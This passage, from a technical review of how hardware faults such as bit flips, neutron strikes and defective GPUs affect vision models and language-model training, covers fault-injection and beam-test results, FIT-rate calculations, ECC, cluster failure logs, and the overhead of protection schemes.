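The best comparison among CNNs is in Li, Hari and colleagues' retrospective, which includes six networks from a single follow-up study that used 8-bit numbers and injected faults into activations throughout. AlexNet had the highest share of harmful faults, 0.8%, followed by ShuffleNet at 0.7%, SqueezeNet at 0.35%, GoogLeNet at 0.3% and ResNet-50 at 0.25%. VGG-19, which does far more operations than AlexNet, had the lowest share, 0.15%.

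Larger language models also tend to tolerate individual faults better. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, ran six models from three families on an A100 and flipped bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions used. On average, one flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and in each family the larger model had the lower rate. But in the Llama 3.2 family, an error that reached a component's output was more likely to change the answer in the larger model. Normalization layers were the most robust components. Bhaduri and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they damaged the stored scaling numbers, while Chai and colleagues disturbed the calculation.

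### Whether size itself raises vulnerability

The net effect of size depends on how many faults occur and what share of them do harm. The table multiplies these two numbers for pairs of networks tested in the same way. It assumes that activation faults occur in proportion to MACs, as Liu, Singh and colleagues do, and that weight faults occur in proportion to the number of weights.

| Smaller and larger network | Location of the faults | Increase in MACs or weights | Harmful share, smaller network | Harmful share, larger network | Increase in expected harmful faults |
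|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet-50 | 8-bit activations | 5.8 times | 0.8% | 0.25% | 1.8 times |
| AlexNet, VGG-19 | 8-bit activations | 28 times | 0.8% | 0.15% | 5.2 times |
| DeiT-Tiny, DeiT-Base | Activations, normal range only | 13.9 times | 2.49% | 0.98% | 5.5 times |
| ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small | 32-bit weights | 3.9 times | 2.93% | 3.18% | 4.3 times |

For faults in activations, the expected number of harmful faults per image rises with network size, but much more slowly than the number of operations. The DeiT figure is the least certain because the weighting is doubtful. All these increases are for the same kind of chip at the same utilization.

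For faults in 32-bit weights, the increase is close to proportional to the number of weights, because each extra weight adds a top exponent bit. The measured shares for ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small differ by less than their margins of error, so the extra 0.4 in the last row is probably chance.

With 8-bit weights, the larger ViTs that He, Liu and colleagues tested may be no more vulnerable than the smaller ones, or even less vulnerable. But their experiments flipped many bits at once, and a network's tolerance of many small errors does not show how often a single flip would change an answer.

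Larger networks are therefore more vulnerable mainly because they have more bits and operations for faults to hit. None of these vision experiments shows that a single fault is clearly more dangerous in a larger network of the same design, and several show that it is less dangerous. The number format can matter more than size. Changing NiN from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers cut the share of faults that were harmful by a factor of 5.8, which is more than the difference between AlexNet and VGG-19.

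## Neutron-beam tests of vision models on GPUs and TPUs

A neutron beam causes real faults in whichever part of the chip it hits, whereas in fault injection the experimenter chooses which bits to flip. Researchers can therefore use a beam to measure how often hardware gives wrong answers. They place the chip in the beam, run a network on the same pictures repeatedly, and compare each output with a correct one recorded beforehand.

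### From error counts to a FIT rate

About 13 high-energy neutrons an hour pass through each square centimetre at sea level, according to the industry standard cited in Rech's slides on CNN reliability. The ChipIR beamline at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England delivers about 3.5 million per square centimetre every second, with a similar range of energies. That is roughly 970 million times the natural rate, so one minute in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 1,840 years at sea level.

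The number of neutrons per square centimetre that a chip receives during a test is the fluence. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) gives the usual formula for turning an error count into a cross-section:

cross-section = number of errors ÷ fluence

The cross-section is an area, in square centimetres. It is the size of an imaginary target on which every neutron hit would cause an error. Multiplying it by the natural rate and by a billion hours gives the FIT rate:

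FIT rate = cross-section × 13 × 10⁹

Suppose a GPU makes 27 errors during about 2.6 hours in the ChipIR beam, where it receives a fluence of 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. Dividing the errors by the fluence gives a cross-section of 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres, which corresponds to a FIT rate of 10.5.

Neutrons strike at random, so repeating a test would give a different error count. With 27 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 39. It takes around 100 errors to narrow the interval to 20% either side of the count. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes a test with over 15 hours of effective beam time that still had wide error bars because it used only one GPU.

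A much stronger beam would cause more errors per hour, but two neutrons might disturb the same run, which almost never happens in nature. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* by keeping the rate below one error per 1,000 runs.

### Six vision transformers on a Coral Edge TPU

Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) ran the first beam test of vision transformers on a TPU, reported in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*. They used Google's 2-watt Edge TPU, which calculates with 8-bit integers and has no error protection on its input buffers. Rech Junior, Rech and colleagues had already tested CNNs on this chip.

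Coelho and colleagues connected each TPU to a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that sent 64-by-64-pixel images to the TPU and checked its answers. The Raspberry Pi stayed out of the beam, so any errors had to come from the TPU.

They tested 18 configurations, including six complete models, for more than 266 hours. This equals about 29 million years of natural exposure at the paper's conversion rate of 1,844 years per 60 seconds in the beam. The paper instead gives more than 258 billion years, probably because it printed "years" instead of "hours", since 29 million years is about 258 billion hours. The beam facility's article, de Laune (2025), *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*, repeats the 258 billion years but also gives a figure of 250 million years. The mistake does not affect comparisons between the models.

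The table compares the models' rates of silent data corruption (SDC), where any change in the output scores counts as SDC. An attention head is one of the comparisons between patches that a transformer layer runs in parallel.

| Model | Attention heads | Head size | How it turns the picture into vectors | SDC rate relative to ViT-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT | 8 | – | Overlapping convolutions | 0.58 |
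| ViT-8 | 8 | 128 | Separate patches of 8 by 8 pixels | 1 |
| ViT-16 | 16 | 256 | Separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 5.31 |
| EfficientFormer L1, L3 and L7 | 8 | Increases from L1 to L7 | Repeated patch embedding | Similar to ViT-16 |

ViT-16, the larger of the two standard ViTs, had over five times the silent data corruption (SDC) rate of ViT-8. But the EfficientFormer models L1, L3 and L7 all had similar rates, even though L3 and L7 are both about 2.5 times the size of L1.

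Coelho and colleagues attribute this pattern to the number of attention heads. To test this, they ran parts of the models separately in the beam. A single head of size 256 had about the same SDC rate as one of size 128, but a transformer encoder with 16 heads of size 256 had 2.51 times the rate of an encoder with eight heads of size 128. They concluded that the SDC rate depends on the number of heads and hardly at all on their size.

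This explanation is plausible but not proven. No two of the six models differ only in the number of heads, and ViT-8 and ViT-16 also differ in head size and patch size. If the error rate were proportional to the number of heads, doubling the heads would double the rate. The measured increases were larger, 2.51 times for the encoders and 5.31 times for the complete models, so something else probably contributed. Head size could also matter more when many heads run in the same network than when one runs alone.

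The number of heads does not predict SDC rates across different designs either. The EfficientFormers have half as many heads as ViT-16 but about the same rate. Coelho and colleagues attribute this tentatively to the EfficientFormers' more complicated structure, which includes convolutional blocks and repeats the patch embedding several times.

The paper's general claim that errors become more likely as models grow is therefore based mainly on ViT-8, ViT-16 and their encoders. The EfficientFormers are a counterexample, at least for errors per hour. Their errors per image would still rise with size if the larger models took longer to process each image.

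### Errors in the patch embedding

Only a small share of the SDCs in the complete models were critical, meaning they changed the predicted class. In those cases, the correct class was still among the five with the highest scores. The other SDCs shifted the probability of the predicted class by about 4% in the two standard ViTs, 1.4% in CCT and 1.5 to 2.4% in the EfficientFormers.

To find out where critical errors start, Coelho and colleagues separately tested four parts of the standard ViTs in the beam: the patch embedding (the step that turns patches into vectors), the first attention block, the first complete transformer layer and the final classifier. They saved the wrong outputs from each part and later inserted them into a complete model to see whether the answer changed. This method uses errors caused by real neutrons and, like fault injection, lets researchers trace each error to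 the part where it started.

The transformer layer had the highest SDC rate, but its errors rarely changed the predicted class. About 15% of SDCs in the patch embedding were critical in ViT-8's configuration and 20% in ViT-16's.

One reason is that every later layer depends on the patch embedding's output. Another is that attention and feed-forward blocks add their results to the vectors they receive, so much of the correct information survives an error in the added part. The patch embedding produces the first vectors, so its output isn't added to any earlier ones.

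The size of the initial error was a poor predictor of its effect. On average, critical errors were about as large as harmless ones when they left the damaged part, and they differed in size only in the complete model's output. This may be specific to 8-bit chips, because their number format limits how large an error can be.

CCT had the lowest rate of both SDCs and critical SDCs. Its convolutions overlap, so each vector contains some information from neighbouring areas of the picture. Coelho and colleagues suggest that this redundancy makes the model more resilient. Redundancy could explain why errors do less harm in CCT, but it is less clear why it would reduce the number of changed outputs, since even a tiny change counts as an SDC.

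### What ECC does under a beam

Data-centre GPUs have ECC on their main on-chip memories, so the Edge TPU's results do not apply directly to them. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured the effect of ECC by testing an older NVIDIA GPU, the K40, with ECC on and off. They ran ResNet and the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN.

ECC reduced the number of harmless SDCs but not the number of critical ones. With ECC on, the critical share of SDCs rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN.

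The paper's figures for the total SDC rate are hard to reconcile with these shares. The paper reports that the rate with ECC on was 21% "less than" with ECC off for YOLOv1, 13.6% less for Faster R-CNN and 22% less for ResNet. If both the totals and the shares are right, the rate of critical errors rose sixfold in YOLOv1 and more than fourfold in Faster R-CNN with ECC on, and there is no obvious way for ECC to cause that.

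More likely, the rates fell to 21%, 13.6% and 22% of their former values. Critical errors would then have become 1.6 times as frequent in YOLOv1 and 0.7 times as frequent in Faster R-CNN. This fits much better with the paper's statement that ECC greatly reduced harmless errors but not critical ones.

Tests of plain matrix multiplication suggest why. One neutron often corrupted many numbers in the output matrix, sometimes a whole rectangular block. Faults in registers and caches usually corrupted a single number or a line of numbers, and ECC corrected most of these errors. Faults in the scheduling circuits, which ECC does not protect, could corrupt a whole block. NVIDIA GPUs run calculations in groups of 32, called warps, so a single scheduling fault can corrupt all 32 results.

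ECC also made crashes and other detected errors up to 30% more frequent on the K40, because it stops the program when it detects a double bit flip. Without ECC, the program might have continued with a wrong number. Stopping is usually better in a safety-critical system, but it makes the system temporarily unavailable. Detected errors were more common than silent ones in every network tested.

Vision transformers (ViTs) seem to behave similarly. In *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report more than 70 hours of beam tests with 12 ViTs on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. They also used the tests to design a correction method. According to a summary by Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, ECC reduced SDCs without eliminating them and may have increased the rate of detected errors. Faults in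 the warp scheduler or in the memory shared by a core's calculations could produce huge or invalid numbers, which led to wrong classifications.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the K40 with a beam two centimetres across to avoid the separate memory chips on the board, which hold most of a network's weights. Their results therefore apply only to ECC in registers, caches and other memory inside the GPU. ECC could prevent a larger share of critical errors in main memory, where a flipped exponent bit in a stored weight can ruin every later prediction.

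### Network size and GPU error rates

In the K40 tests, Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times the SDC rate of YOLO. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to the greater computation in more accurate networks, since the error rate rises with the hardware resources in use.

The networks also ran on different software. YOLO used Darknet, a program written in C and NVIDIA's CUDA language, while Faster R-CNN used Caffe and ResNet used Torch. Part of the tenfold difference may come from how these programs divide the work and how often they exchange data with the main processor, so it does not cleanly measure the effect of model size.

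Tests of matrix multiplication on a newer GPU, the V100, give better evidence that using more hardware causes more errors. Without Tensor Cores, the SDC rate was about twice as high with 32-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. This is close to the expected increase, because the 32-bit version uses twice as much of the GPU's resources.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used matrices large enough to fill each GPU. They note that smaller ones would have given lower FIT rates by leaving part of the chip idle. A larger network can therefore raise the FIT rate by using more of the chip, but only until the whole chip is in use.

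### Pictures the network is unsure of

The choice of test images can affect the result more than many differences between networks do. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-B and Swin-B at ChipIR on three RTX A2000 workstation GPUs. They kept ECC on throughout, and the beam covered only the GPU core.

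They first ran both networks, without any faults, on all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. For each correct answer, they defined the network's confidence as the highest class probability minus the second highest. Confidence was 96% for one picture of a dog but only 0.1% for one of an ambulance, because the network gave several kinds of vehicle similar probabilities.

For each network, the researchers then made four batches of 32 pictures. One held the pictures it predicted correctly with the least confidence, another held those it predicted correctly with the most confidence, and the other two held random pictures.

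The table shows FIT rates converted from the published cross-sections. The error counts are estimates, calculated as if every batch received the average fluence of 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre.

| Pictures | Network | Critical errors, FIT | Estimated number of critical errors per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | Average of both | 10.7 | 27 |
| Most confident | Swin-B | 2.4 | 6 |
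| Most confident | ViT-B | 2.0 | 5 |
| Random | Swin-B | 1.9 | 5 |
| Random | ViT-B | 0.7 | 2 |

The pictures classified with the least confidence had 7.79 times as many critical errors as the random ones on average. For ViT-B and one of the random batches, the ratio was 22.13, but that random batch probably had only one critical error, so a second would have halved the ratio.

The pictures with the most confident predictions had 2.19 times as many critical errors as the random ones, although those predictions should be the hardest to disturb. This difference could also easily be chance, with only an estimated two to six errors per batch.

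A much larger software simulation supports the main finding. It corrupted activations in a pattern based on hardware faults and tested each fault on every picture that the network normally classified correctly. Faults changed the answer about 51% of the time for the pictures the network was least confident about and 1.5% of the time for those it was most confident about. The averages over all confidence levels were 2.7% for Swin-B and 4.5% for ViT-B.

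Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues conclude that testing a network on randomly chosen pictures can severely underestimate its vulnerability. This is true for a system that often sees difficult pictures, such as a car camera in fog. Random selection is not biased for a system whose pictures resemble ImageNet, because a large enough sample would include the right share of pictures that the network classifies with low confidence. But a batch of 32 may contain hardly any of these, so the result depends on which pictures are drawn.

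The difference is large enough to matter for safety limits. ISO 26262 sets a target of 10 FIT for a complete car system with the strictest safety rating, and the processor is allowed only a share of that. On random pictures, both networks had critical error rates well below 10 FIT. On the pictures where the networks were least confident, the average rate was slightly above 10 FIT, even with ECC on. At these average rates, a million GPUs at sea level would have a critical error about once a month on random pictures and about once every four days on the low-confidence ones.

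### Protons and heavy ions

Neutrons cause most radiation faults near the ground, but electronics in space must also withstand protons and heavy ions. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*, compared ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT and DeiT, in tests with both kinds of radiation at three facilities. The networks ran on NVIDIA's TX2, a small module that combines a GPU and CPUs.

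Heavy ions can cause latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may destroy it unless the power is cut. The TX2 had no latch-ups at temperatures up to 80 °C when hit by ions with a linear energy transfer (the energy an ion gives up along its path) of 37 MeV·cm²/mg. This result is useful to spacecraft designers, but a larger model would not make latch-up more likely unless it changed the chip's temperature or voltage.

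The experiments also tested how ions with lower energy transfer and protons changed the networks' outputs and made the networks unavailable. Such results can show how a fault spreads through a CNN or a transformer, but they cannot be converted directly into failure rates on the ground because the particles deposit different amounts of energy.

### Beam tests and fault injection

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested how well software fault injection, which cannot reach schedulers and control circuits, can reproduce the effects of a neutron beam. They compared beam results for YOLOv3 on the V100 with results from several kinds of injected fault. They flipped single bits and also replaced values with random numbers or zeros, either in one calculation or across a whole warp.

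The mixture of faults gave a share of critical errors close to the share in the beam. This was 8.66 times the share from single-bit flips alone with 32-bit numbers, and 3.53 times with 16-bit numbers. Injecting only single-bit flips into the results of instructions can therefore make a network look much safer than it is.

The injections used only pictures on which the beam had already caused critical errors, and those pictures may have been unusually prone to errors. The close match with the beam results is therefore somewhat less impressive than it seems. The comparison between kinds of injected fault is less affected, because all kinds were tested on the same pictures.

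Detailed circuit simulation can reach the same hidden parts of a chip as a beam, but it is extremely slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that simulating the faults for one version of a matrix multiplication would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years. Beam tests are a practical alternative for measuring how often a whole chip fails.

Beam tests are much less practical for comparing many networks or pictures. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues calculate that giving each ImageNet validation picture one hour of beam time would take 5.7 years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because an hour may produce no errors. At the average fluence in their study, a batch with no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2 FIT.

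The same problem makes it hard to measure the effect of model size in a beam. Telling apart two networks whose critical error rates differ by 25% would take about 130 critical errors on each. At the average rate for random pictures on the RTX A2000, collecting that many would take over 100 hours of beam time per network on one GPU, or about 35 hours on three GPUs at once. The beam tests so far have therefore been better at finding large differences, such as the fivefold one between ViT-8 and ViT-16, than at measuring how errors grow with each added layer.

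A beam test also reveals little about the cause of an error, because the experimenter sees the wrong output but not which transistor the neutron hit or how the fault spread. Running parts of a network separately, as Coelho and colleagues did, narrows down the fault's location. Roquet and colleagues combined their beam tests with more than 600 hours of software simulation for the same reason.

Beam tests also leave out failures with causes other than radiation, such as manufacturing defects, wear or an unstable power supply. Measuring those failures requires records from large numbers of chips in everyday use.

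## Failure records from large GPU and TPU clusters

The most useful records of chip failures in everyday use come from training large language models. These jobs use more chips than any other AI work, often for weeks, and they expose failures quickly because all the chips train one model together. At each step, every chip computes gradients from its share of the work and then waits for the others, so if one chip stops, the rest usually stop too, and the operator has to find out why. A data centre that labels photographs could lose a GPU without interrupting the others, and people might not notice a wrong label.

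### Errors on the Delta supercomputer

Delta is a supercomputer at the University of Illinois that runs scientific simulations and machine learning. Cui, Patke and colleagues collected two and a half years of error messages from Delta's GPUs for *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). They counted identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds of each other as one error.

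The first version of the study reports 63,253 errors on 206 nodes, which are servers with four or eight GPUs each. The nodes held 448 A100s and 400 A40s, a less powerful GPU. Each node averaged 67 hours between errors, so the 206 nodes together logged an error about every 20 minutes.

Cui and colleagues concluded that GPU memory was about 30 times more resilient than the rest of the GPU hardware. They excluded "uncontained" memory errors from this comparison, which made up 61% of all errors, because over 90% of them came from a few GPUs, mostly during testing. When a GPU detects a memory error that ECC cannot correct, it tries to stop only the program using the damaged address. The error is uncontained if that attempt fails. Including these errors would reverse the result, with memory errors outnumbering all others by about three to two.

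The exclusion is reasonable for estimating how a typical GPU behaves in service. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, covers only regular operation, in which its A100s had 11 uncontained errors in 895 days. But anyone who buys hundreds of GPUs will probably get some bad ones. In the first version, leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error raised the average time between errors from 67 to 190 node-hours.

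The "GPU hardware" category also includes problems that may not be physical faults. During regular operation, the A100s logged 14,821 errors and recovery events. Of these, 8,863 came from the memory management unit, which translates the addresses programs use and can report an error when a user's program has a bug. Another 3,857 came from the GPU system processor, a small helper chip whose built-in software can fail. Only 34 were uncorrectable memory errors, so most of the A100 errors had little to do with how many bits a model stores.

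### Larger memory on the H100

Delta's H100s have 2.4 times as much memory as its A100s, so comparing them gives some evidence on whether more memory means more errors.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days of regular operation | 895 | 146 |
| Memory per GPU (gigabytes) | 40 | 96 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPU-hours per uncorrectable memory error | 283,000 | 89,000 |
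| Failed attempts to replace a faulty memory row | 0 | 8 |
| GPU system processor errors | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors in NVLink, the connection between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 |

Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100. The difference in memory capacity would account for a factor of 2.4, leaving a factor of about 1.3. Cui and colleagues suggest that a lower signalling voltage and hotter memory stacks may explain the rest, but with only 34 and 24 errors, the remaining 1.3 could easily be chance. The full 3.2-fold difference is probably real, unless a few bad H100s produced most of the errors.

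The H100s also had a different mix of errors, with 17 of their 24 flipping two bits at once. The A100s had one such error in more than four times as many GPU-hours, and their other 33 were repeated single-bit errors at the same address. This fits NVIDIA's report that multi-bit errors are becoming relatively more common.

Each GPU of either model can replace up to 512 faulty memory rows with spares. Cui and colleagues attribute the eight failed replacements on the H100s to a shortage of spare rows, whose number did not increase with memory capacity. But the logs list only 16 successful replacements across the 608 H100s, so no GPU can have used up 512 spare rows in that period. Spare rows may have run out in one part of a GPU's memory, or the replacements may have failed for another reason.

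The recovery features kept H100 GPUs usable after 92% of their uncorrectable memory errors. The user's work could still be lost, because containing an error means ending the program that uses the damaged memory.

Apart from their memory, the H100s were far more reliable than the other group of GPUs. Delta's H100s share a module with a CPU. Cui and colleagues think this may have reduced connection faults, so H100s on separate boards may behave differently. The two groups ran at similar temperatures and did similar work, but the H100 record covers less than five months.

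### Interruptions in Llama 3 and Gemini training

About 74% of the jobs on Delta used a single GPU. Meta trained the largest version of its language model Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists GPU failures, including NVLink errors, (30.1%) and failures of the GPUs' HBM (17.2%) as the two largest hardware categories. Other causes included network and software problems. Automated recovery still kept the run training more than 90% of the time.

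Silent data corruption caused six interruptions, or 1.4% of the unexpected ones, which is about one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models on TPUs. This estimate cannot be converted to a failure rate per chip without the number of TPUs.

### Failure rate per GPU and larger clusters

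Llama 3's rate per GPU follows from the published totals:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

21.2 million GPU-hours ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 51,000 GPU-hours per interruption

One GPU would therefore cause an interruption about every 5.8 years, a rate of 19,700 FIT. This figure includes each GPU's share of the network, server and software failures. Counting only the 78% of interruptions that Meta attributed to hardware gives one per 65,000 GPU-hours. Silent corruption occurred once per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about 280 FIT. This rate is much less certain because it is based on only six events, and its 95% range runs from one per 1.6 million to one per 9.7 million GPU-hours.

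ByteDance's records suggest a similar overall failure rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports more than 100 recoveries from failures during a run of several weeks on over 10,000 GPUs. If the run lasted four weeks, it had roughly one failure per 67,000 GPU-hours.

*TrainMover* (2024) reports that training jobs now commonly use tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In the table, the row for 16,384 GPUs comes from Meta's record. The other rows are extrapolations that assume failures are independent and their number grows in proportion to the number of GPUs.

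| GPUs in one job | Time between unexpected interruptions | Time between HBM failures | Time between noticed silent corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (extrapolated) | 2 days | 12 days | 144 days |
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 3.1 hours | 18 hours | 9 days |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 30 minutes | 2.9 hours | 35 hours |
| 300,000 (extrapolated) | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |

Such extrapolations are rough. For jobs on 1,024 GPUs, the table gives a mean time to failure of two days, but *TrainMover* cites a figure of 7.9 hours reported by Meta, about a sixth as long. At that rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every five minutes. Differences in the chips, the surrounding equipment and the definition of failure may all contribute to the gap.

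Failure rates for newer chips are less certain. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin GPUs have 3.6 times as much memory as the H100s in the Llama 3 run. If HBM failures grew in proportion to capacity, as the Delta comparison tentatively suggests, a job on 100,000 of the newer GPUs would have an HBM failure every 49 minutes and an unexpected interruption of any kind about every 21 minutes. Better protection or manufacturing could lower both rates, as happened with the H100's NVLink.

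Frequent failures also increase the demand for chips, because an operator needs spares to keep a large job running. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all of its 800 GPUs at once. The operator needed 20% more GPUs if recovery from a failure took 40 minutes, but only 5% more if it took five minutes.

### Training on faulty nodes

Unlike a crash, which delays training, silent corruption can change the model being trained. To see how, Ma and colleagues studied 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they computed wrong results. They paired each with a healthy node and trained identical language models on both. The software fixed the order of every calculation so that healthy nodes would always produce identical numbers, which meant that any difference on a faulty node was a hardware error.

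They first compared the output of every attention and feed-forward part. After each comparison, they replaced the faulty node's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors in this test. On the worst node, about 2.9% of the values from attention were wrong in the forward pass. The least affected node made errors in only one type of calculation, at a rate of about one value in 10¹⁴. Errors often came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by factors of more than 100.

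These errors changed the gradients only slightly. For 12 of the 15 nodes, the error did not exceed 2% of the size of the correct gradient in any training step. On the worst node, it reached 5.1%.

Ma and colleagues then trained models from scratch without correcting any errors. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, looked the same on every faulty node as on the healthy one, but the weights gradually drifted away from the healthy model's. On one node, nothing differed until step 450, when the first error occurred and the weights began to diverge quickly.

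The weights drifted about equally fast on most nodes, even though some nodes made far more errors than others. This suggests that a small error is enough to change the course of training, and that ordinary training then widens the gap. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on question-answering tasks, most faulty nodes gave about the same accuracy as the healthy one. On one task, CosmosQA, the affected models disagreed with the healthy model on about 5 to 6% of answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed slightly more of the answers, 6.7%.

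The exception was one node where the loss jumped near the end of the CosmosQA training. Its finished model answered every test question wrongly, while the healthy node's model got 91% right. Other nodes had similar jumps in the middle of training, but their models recovered in the remaining steps.

The experiment exaggerates the effect of one defective node in a large cluster, because each model ran entirely on faulty hardware. In a cluster, averaging the defective node's gradients with those from healthy chips would dilute many small errors, but an enormous or invalid number could still spoil the average for every chip.

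### Errors that fade and errors that persist

Faulty nodes produce errors at unpredictable times and places, so researchers use fault injection to find out which ones affect training. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models 7,664 times while injecting error patterns taken from a simulation of the H100's circuits. Between 57 and 76% of the runs ended with normal prediction quality, depending on the number format and model size. Faults in at most 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on prediction quality, but faults in 5% or more could degrade the model or crash the run.

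Where an error occurs also affects whether its effect lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in attention's queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but raised it the most by the end of training. Errors in the values, the attention output and the feed-forward part caused larger initial jumps in the loss that faded.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes, while errors in the backward pass caused lasting damage. Tyagi and colleagues partly disagree, since forward-pass errors did lasting harm in their runs and errors in the weights' gradients did little harm. One likely reason is that Tyagi and colleagues averaged gradients over 16 GPUs, which dilutes an error from any one of them, while Altenbernd and colleagues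 used a single GPU. All three studies injected errors far more often than Meta or Google has reported them occurring.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU's logic gates with permanent defects that held one point in the circuit at 0 or 1. About 51% of the corrupted values became zero, and 48% became other ordinary numbers. Only 1% became infinite or invalid, the kind of value that training software commonly checks for. Such checks may still detect more than 1% of defects, because one defect can corrupt thousands of values and a check needs to catch only one infinite or invalid value.

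Of the corruptions that did not set the whole value to zero, fewer than 40% flipped only a single bit. The exponent bits were the least affected. The corrupted values also formed regular patterns in memory, for example at every eighth or sixteenth position, because the GPU handles numbers in groups. Injecting random single-bit flips therefore imitates these defects poorly. It flips the top exponent bit, the most dangerous one in 32-bit weights, too often. Random flips remain a reasonable model for neutron strikes on unprotected memory.

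### Model size and unnoticed errors

Logs from working clusters include failures that no injection tool or beam can produce, such as loose connections, worn parts and faulty firmware. The logs are strong evidence that using more chips for longer brings more failures, but they don't isolate the effect of model size. To do that, an operator would have to run a small and a large network on the same chips for the same time and compare the failures. Meta's figures come from one large model, and Delta's come from a mixture of jobs whose model sizes Cui and colleagues did not record. A larger model may fail more often simply because its developers train it on more chips.

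Records from a single machine can also reflect that machine's peculiarities. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) addresses this by combining logs from 10,693 A100-generation GPUs in three supercomputers, including Delta. The logs cover 67.8 million GPU-hours, about three times as many as the Llama 3 record. But they contain only errors that ECC reported, so they leave out wrong results from the arithmetic circuits.

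None of these records include silent corruption that went unnoticed. Meta's six events are a minimum, because they include only corruption that interrupted the run and that engineers then traced. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, nobody could have identified the faulty nodes from the loss. Some of those nodes had passed their initial checks and became faulty only after customers had trained on them. If GPUs were defective as often as CPUs, at about 1 in 1,000, the Llama 3 run would have included about 16 defective GPUs, so the true number of corruptions could be well above six.

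The cause of the corruption also matters for predicting how it will grow. Ma and colleagues say that silent corruption in large training runs usually comes from hidden defects, and Altenbernd and colleagues call radiation a comparatively rare cause at ground level. A defective chip can make errors repeatedly, so removing it may prevent many of them. Neutron radiation strikes every chip, so an operator can't prevent the errors it causes by screening chips in advance.

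### Vehicles and other devices

None of these studies covers vision systems in vehicles, cameras or phones. Tung and colleagues describe fault injection as standard in automotive safety work, but it can't measure how often chips fail on the road.

Failure rates from clusters are a poor substitute for rates measured in vehicles. The rate of noticed silent corruption during Llama 3's training, 280 FIT, is 28 times ISO 26262's strictest target for a complete car system. But an H100 is much larger than most chips in cars and ran under heavy load for weeks, and the 280 FIT figure counts interruptions to training rather than image-recognition errors. A vehicle's chip must also withstand vibration and wide temperature swings, which a data centre largely avoids.

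Collecting a comparable record from vehicles would also be harder. A wrong label on one video frame doesn't interrupt the system, and the next frame may be correct. To count such errors, a manufacturer would have to save the frames and rerun them on a healthy chip.

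## Trials of protection against faults and what it costs

Protecting a network against faults takes extra computing, which adds to the demand for hardware. The simplest method is duplication, running the network twice on each picture and comparing the answers. This doubles the operations, whatever the network's size. A third run lets the program take a majority vote instead of only detecting a mismatch. In the earlier example of a billion cameras running ViT-B/16 in data centres, duplication would raise the number of H100s from 3.5 million to 7 million. A method with 5% overhead would add about 175,000.

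Duplication also misses some faults. If a bit flips in a stored weight, both runs use the wrong weight and produce the same wrong answer. A permanent defect can also cause the same error twice if both runs use the same circuit.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance, a technique from 1984, checks a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

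The program adds up each column of A, which gives (4, 6), and each row of B, which gives (11, 15). It then multiplies the two sets of sums together:

4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134

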